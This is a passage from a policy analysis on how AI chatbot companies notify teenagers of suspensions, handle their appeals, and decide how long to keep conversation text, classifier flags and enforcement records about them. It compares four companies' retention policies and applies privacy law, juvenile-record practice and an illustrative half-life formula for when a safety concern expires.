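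The tone of a reply or notice matters as much as its content. Child safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) approved of chatbot replies that gave facts and resources, sounded empathetic and left room for the conversation to continue. The 24 parents interviewed for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) wanted a chatbot to respond to a child's intentions and feelings, and to pass serious cases to people they trust. For a short suspension, Sam's notice might read: "Your story on 4 March described killing classmates. We've paused your account until 11 March while a person checks whether anyone is in danger. If it was fiction, tell us here." This gives Sam the reason for the suspension, its end date and a way to respond, without labelling Sam.

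The criminologist John Braithwaite's work on shame also supports setting an end date. He argued that shaming people leads to more crime when it shuts them out and less when forgiveness and acceptance follow. When Sam's suspension ends, the account should work as it did before, with no lasting badge and no stricter rules unless new evidence justifies them.

A hidden score is harder to explain, but telling Sam about every score would turn a harmless number into a label, and telling a dangerous user would show them how to avoid detection. A reasonable compromise is to tell all teenagers clearly that software scans their chats and that staff sometimes read them, and to notify a teenager individually only when something changes for them. Some teenagers will still have wrong scores that they never learn about, so the company has to look for those errors by having reviewers check a random sample.

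OpenAI lets users appeal bans and suspensions, but an appeal is usable only if a frightened 13-year-old can reach it after losing the account, without a parent's help, and explain the context in their own words. Someone other than the original reviewer should read the explanation and reply before the suspension ends. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give reasons for restrictions and accept free complaints for at least six months, though it is unclear whether a stand-alone chatbot counts as such a platform.

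Sam can reasonably appeal a suspension over the revenge story by explaining that it was for a horror competition, and if the reviewer agrees, the company should correct the flag. An appeal works less well for the flag from the bleak night, because many suicidal teenagers would also say "I'm fine." Sam should still be able to add that statement to the record and ask for a person to look again, but the chatbot should keep offering help.

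## How long to keep records of a young user

Even if Sam wins an appeal over the revenge story, OpenAI may still hold the story, its classifier score and a record of the suspension. A chatbot company can keep seven kinds of record about a teenager: conversation text, chatbot memory, classifier scores, flags, enforcement history (such as bans and parent alerts), age evidence, and chats copied into training data. The company may need a record of a ban for years to recognise a user who returns, but the messages from the bleak night may no longer describe Sam accurately after a few weeks.

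### What four companies keep

The table draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Europe privacy policy* (the *US privacy policy* has the same retention terms), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The Character.AI column relies mainly on Terms.Law (2026), an automated summary of the company's July 2026 policy.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) | Character.AI |
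|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default for saved chats; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | As long as necessary |
| Chatbot memory | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | No period stated | No period stated | No period stated |
| Classifier scores | No period stated | Up to 7 years after a flag for breaking the rules | No period stated | No period stated |
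| Flagged or reviewed chats | May keep longer for safety; no period stated | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed them | No period stated |
| Enforcement history | May keep banned accounts' data; no period stated | No period stated | Longer where needed to prevent abuse | Longer for security |
| Age evidence | Images deleted within 7 days; date of birth or age estimate kept, no period stated | No period stated | No period stated | ID documents reportedly kept for a week |
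| Training data | De-identified chats survive deletion; no period stated | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats | No period stated |

AI companies are more precise about how long they keep ordinary chats than about how long they keep the records that matter most to a flagged teenager. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six developers' policies, found that all six appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

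Anthropic publishes limits on how long it keeps flagged chats and their scores, although it reserves the right to keep chats longer to combat violations. Claude is for adults, but suppose Sam started using it at 15 and a classifier marked the revenge story as a violation. Under these limits, Anthropic could keep the text until Sam was 17 and the score until Sam was 22. From 17 to 22, nobody could check whether the score was right, because the story would be gone. A score should expire no later than the text or reviewer's note that explains it.

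Google seems to keep less data about teenagers by default. The setting that saves Gemini chats is on by default for users aged 18 or over, which implies that the default is off for younger users, and Google doesn't offer the setting to under-13s. With the setting off, chats stay on the account for 72 hours. However, if a human reviewer reads a chat, Google may keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

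ChatGPT's default settings for linked teens favour keeping more data. OpenAI uses their conversations to improve its models and turns on saved memories where available. Only the parent can change these settings while the accounts are linked. Sam would have to ask Sam's mother to turn off training, or unlink the accounts and lose the safety alerts.

Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, also checks identities for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the images and Anthropic decides how long they are kept, but gives no figure. The one-week figure for Character.AI comes from PiunikaWeb, a technology news site.

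Character.AI may also keep a popular public character active after its creator deletes their account, so a character that a teenager based on their own life could remain after the teenager leaves. The company's policy lets it pass personal data to a buyer, which matters more now that the company is in bankruptcy and looking for a buyer.

### What happens at 18

OpenAI gives users about a week's notice before it removes their teen protections. Other settings stay the same, and OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* doesn't mention deleting chats, memories, flags or enforcement records, so a memory from age 14 appears to carry over into the adult account. OpenAI could use that notice to list what it holds from the user's childhood and offer to delete it.

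The age of the evidence should matter more than the age of the user in deciding how long to keep a record. Automatic deletion at 18 would be simpler, but turning 18 changes a user's risk very little. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account about two months before the user turned 18, so automatic deletion would have removed a recent and alarming record.

### Erasing data from childhood in Europe

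The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask a company to erase their data in certain circumstances, including when the company relied on consent to collect the data through an online service offered to a child. The law's introductory text says this right matters especially to people who consented as children without fully understanding the risks, and that they can still use it as adults. The UK has kept nearly identical rules.

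At 18, Sam could use this right to ask a company to erase a chat from age 15 without claiming that the record was wrong, as a right of correction would require.

But companies don't rely on consent for everything. OpenAI relies on its contract with the user to answer prompts, and on legal obligations or legitimate interests to provide an age-appropriate experience. A safety log probably has a similar basis. If so, Sam would have to object, and OpenAI would have to stop using the data unless it had compelling reasons that outweighed Sam's interests. It could easily show such reasons a month after a credible threat, but would struggle to do so three years after one violent story. It could also refuse if it needed the record for a lawsuit. If OpenAI agrees to delete something, it keeps a record of the deletion request.

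### The American rule for under-13s

The US has no general right like this one. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects only children under 13, on services aimed at them or where the company actually knows their age. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Under the amended rule, a company may keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose it collected the data for. It may not keep the data indefinitely, and it must publish a written policy with a timeframe for deleting it.

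The FTC had already enforced an earlier version of the retention rule. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. Amazon had used some of that data to improve its products, much as chatbot companies use chats.

Sam gets none of this protection at 15. Some state laws cover older teenagers, and OpenAI says that users outside Europe may have rights to erasure and correction "depending on where you live". Oddly, the federal rule stops just before adolescence, when people probably write the most that they later want to forget.

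### When a lawsuit stops deletion

A legal hold requires a company to preserve records that may be evidence, even if it would normally delete them. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, which surprised many users. OpenAI told users that the order didn't change whether it trained its models on their chats. The duty to keep new chats ended in late September 2025.

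So when a teenager deleted a conversation about suicide that June, the company still kept it, despite having promised to delete it. The case had nothing to do with teenagers, and no deletion schedule could have prevented the legal hold. A company can limit the damage by storing held data where reviewers and the chatbot can't use it. It also has less to preserve if it deletes old records on schedule before anyone sues.

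### The case for keeping records

A reviewer who sees only today's message can't tell whether this is a user's first bad evening this month or the fifth. Anthropic notes that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, and that the attack becomes visible only when a system looks at many requests together. A threat of violence can also build up over months, with a mention of a gun in March and a question about a classmate's timetable in May.

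Companies also need records to enforce bans. O'Leary acknowledged that OpenAI's system for spotting returning users had missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. A company that kept no records of banned users would miss every returning user.

Records can also protect teenagers from the company. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI after finding his conversations with ChatGPT, and the case might never have come to light if those chats had been deleted after a month. Companies that face lawsuits have their own reasons to prefer short retention, so regulators should be a little suspicious of a company that deletes flagged chats very quickly and cites privacy as the reason.

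### The case for deleting them

The strongest reason to delete a record is that it may no longer be true of the teenager, and people who read it later will probably believe it anyway. In Altmann and colleagues' experiments, readers expected the same mild symptoms to last longer when they were given a diagnosis. A reviewer who opens a 17-year-old's file and sees a violence flag from age 15 may assume the worst about an ambiguous new message.

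Stored records can also leak. In 2020 a criminal who had stolen the therapy notes of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from individual patients. In 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with teenagers, said that attackers may have obtained the identity documents of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled age appeals. A chatbot company's flagged conversations would be more useful to a blackmailer than either, because the company would already have sorted them by how alarming they are.

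Courts and police can request any record a company still holds. OpenAI says it may keep data longer if it receives a lawful subpoena, so a request can delay a record's deletion as well as lead to its disclosure. The company's policies also allow it to share personal data with government authorities and industry peers for safety and other reasons. If OpenAI warned another company about Sam and later deleted its own record, the other company might still have a copy.

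The risk of a leak or subpoena grows with every year a young user's record is stored, while the record usually becomes less useful. Deleting it sooner reduces that risk, but a breach before deletion would still expose it.

### Sealed records in juvenile courts

American juvenile courts have faced the question of how long to keep records for decades. Most states distinguish sealing a record, which restricts who can see it, from expunging it, which usually means destroying it. The rules vary widely. Illinois requires police to expunge a juvenile arrest record if a year has passed without charges and the young person has gone six months without another arrest. This works much like an expiry date that new evidence can extend.

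When states make people apply for a clean record, most of them get no benefit. J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr (2020) found that only 6.5% of people in Michigan who could ask a court to set aside a conviction had it set aside within five years of becoming eligible. Only about 7% of those who succeeded were arrested again within five years, and their wages rose by more than a fifth within a year or so. They were mostly adults, and judges approved the applications, so they were probably less likely to reoffend than the people who never applied. The low take-up is more useful for deciding how chatbots should keep records, because few 18-year-olds will write to a privacy team about a flag they may not know exists. Records should therefore expire automatically.

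When a court seals a record, it also can't recall copies that background-check companies may already have bought. Similarly, an alert stays with whoever received it.

### What Prevent keeps about children

Britain's Prevent programme, like chatbot monitoring, deals with people who may have done nothing illegal. Teachers, doctors and others refer people they think might be drawn into terrorism, and police and local officials decide whether to offer support. In the year to March 2025, 36% of the 8,778 referrals concerned children aged 11 to 15. Police have generally kept the records for six years after closing a case, then reviewed whether to keep them longer.

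In 2020 the High Court ruled that London's Metropolitan Police had breached data protection law and a 16-year-old boy's right to private life by keeping data from his referral to Prevent at 11. Officers had closed the case, but the force still held the data on several databases. The police couldn't justify holding the record merely because it might one day be useful.

The Southport murders are the strongest evidence for keeping records longer. The teenager who killed three girls in the English town in July 2024 had been referred to Prevent three times, in December 2019, February 2021 and April 2021, when he was 13 and 14. Officials closed the case each time. A government-commissioned review later concluded that they had focused too much on whether he had a clear ideology and may not have given enough weight to the repeated referrals.

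A six-year rule kept all three records available, so longer retention would not have helped. The failure was in judging what the records meant together. But a company that deleted records after a year would have lost the first referral before the second arrived 14 months later, so very short limits can remove the pattern a reviewer needs.

### Calculating when a concern expires

Suppose a reviewed flag is 26% likely to be real, as in the earlier example of a million teenagers. Suppose also that half of the teenagers in such a state leave it every three months. With p₀ as the starting chance, h as this half-life and t as the time since the flag, the chance that the concern was real and still holds is

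p(t) = p₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

A year contains four half-lives, so the chance falls from 26% to 13%, 6.5%, 3.3% and finally about 1.6%.

This calculation leaves out recurrence and people who never leave the state. If one real case in ten lasts indefinitely, the chance after a year is 26% × (0.1 + 0.9/16), or about 4.1%, and time alone never brings it below 2.6%. A long period without new flags should lower it further if a lasting problem would usually show up in the chats.

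The rule for acting on a flag gives a threshold p* below which an action does more harm than good. Setting p(t) equal to p* gives the expiry time:

t = h × log₂(p₀ / p*)

The same flag therefore expires at different times for different purposes. Under the earlier illustrative thresholds, it justifies an alert to a parent for about five weeks and a helpline message for about 17 months, but it never justifies calling the police.

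The next table applies the formula to four kinds of concern, all starting at 26%. The third column shows the lowest chance that still justifies being more careful with the teenager. The numbers are invented, though the half-lives follow the evidence that suicidal thoughts change quickly and bullying is fairly stable.

| Concern | Half-life | Lowest useful chance | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
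| Suicidal crisis | 2 weeks | 0.5% | 11 weeks |
| Violence towards others | 3 months | 1% | 14 months |
| Disordered eating | 6 months | 2% | 22 months |
| Bullying others | 12 months | 10% | 17 months |

Bullying lasts longest, but its records aren't kept the longest, because missing it usually does less harm than missing an eating disorder. The 11-week figure for a suicidal crisis applies to a single episode. A teenager who has several probably has a lasting tendency, so the half-life should be much longer.

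Doubling a concern's half-life doubles the time until its record expires, but doubling the starting chance adds only one half-life. Companies should therefore put most effort into measuring how long each kind of concern lasts. They could check in with consenting teenagers some weeks after a flag and follow them for a year or two.

### Renewing and sealing a record

New evidence should restart the retention period, and an old record can make that evidence much stronger. In the earlier example, the classifier and reviewers together flagged 72% of dangerous teenagers and 0.02% of the others, so a dangerous teenager was 3,600 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. If a second flag arrives a year after the first, the probability of danger before counting the second flag is 1.6%. Multiplying the odds by 3,600 raises that probability to 98%.

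That figure is far too high for most teenagers, because it is calculated as if two mistakes about the same person were unrelated. A teenager who writes horror stories will keep triggering the same mistake. If that teenager has a 10% chance of another false flag, a dangerous teenager is only about seven times as likely to get a second flag, and the figure falls to about 11%. The log should therefore record why each flag occurred. "Two violence flags" could badly mislead a reviewer, while "two horror stories, no real people named" would let the reviewer see that the second flag adds very little.

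Sealing a record is a middle way between using it and deleting it. While a violence flag is active, for 14 months in this example, it can influence replies and reviews. It could then stay sealed until three years after the last confirmed concern, when the company would delete it. During the sealed period, only a person reviewing a new serious flag could open it. A reviewer handling the second Southport referral could then still have seen the first. A dismissed flag should be sealed only if the dismissal was doubtful, a rule the High Court's reasoning about the 16-year-old roughly supports.

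Bans need a separate retention rule. To recognise a returning user, a company needs an identifier, a date and a brief reason. It can delete the conversation much sooner, once any appeal is over. It needs to keep even less evidence of age. Once Sam is an adult, OpenAI needs to record only that fact and could delete every earlier guess about Sam's age.

### Keeping safety records out of training and memory

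An expiry date is useless if copies remain elsewhere. Anthropic notes that deleting a chat does not remove it from models already trained on it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* makes the same point about developers generally. A flagged teen conversation can reliably expire only if developers keep it out of general training from the start, regardless of the account's training setting.

Safety classifiers are a harder case because they need examples of how teenagers really write. Google lists updating safety classifiers among its reasons for processing chats. A company could use conversations from volunteers, as YouthSafe did, and keep a small, access-controlled test set of real flagged chats, with names removed and a separate deletion date for the set.

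Safety records should also be separate from personalisation. OpenAI already keeps its safety summaries apart from ChatGPT's general memory. A chatbot may need a record that a user was suicidal last week, but that record shouldn't affect which stories or study topics it suggests.

### Teenagers whose problems last

The hardest cases for the scheme are the minority of teenagers who really are dangerous for years. In the earlier example, 72 of the 272 teenagers still flagged after review were real cases. If seven of those 72 have a lasting problem, whether their records are kept depends on how often their chats trigger a confirmed new flag.

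| Months with a new flag | No new flag within 14 months | No new flag within 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 49% | 16% |

At the higher rate, the company would almost always renew the record in time. At the lower rate, it would seal the records of three or four of the seven and delete about one. If the teenager whose record was deleted triggered another flag later, the company would treat it as a first flag, with a 26% chance of danger. Under the illustrative thresholds, that chance is still high enough to justify human review and an alert to a parent. Losing the older record matters mainly for a police referral, because that record might have pushed the chance above 50%.

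Research on arrests suggests that some risks last longer than three years. Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura (2009) studied people first arrested in New York in 1980 and estimated how long they had to go without another arrest before their risk matched that of other people their age. For those arrested at 16, it took almost five years after a burglary or serious assault and 8.5 years after a robbery. But an arrest for robbery is much stronger evidence than a violent message, and a risk can stay above average while being far too small to act on. The study supports keeping records of confirmed attack planning for longer, perhaps five years with a human review each year, but not records of a flag based on a story.

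Longer retention also gives the 200 harmless teenagers who were still flagged more time to be falsely flagged again. If each has a 1% chance of another false flag in any month, about 26 of them will get one within 14 months. If every flag automatically renewed a record, those 26 would look like lasting cases. A person should therefore confirm the new evidence before the retention period restarts, and a flag that came only from stricter scoring of an already flagged account shouldn't count.
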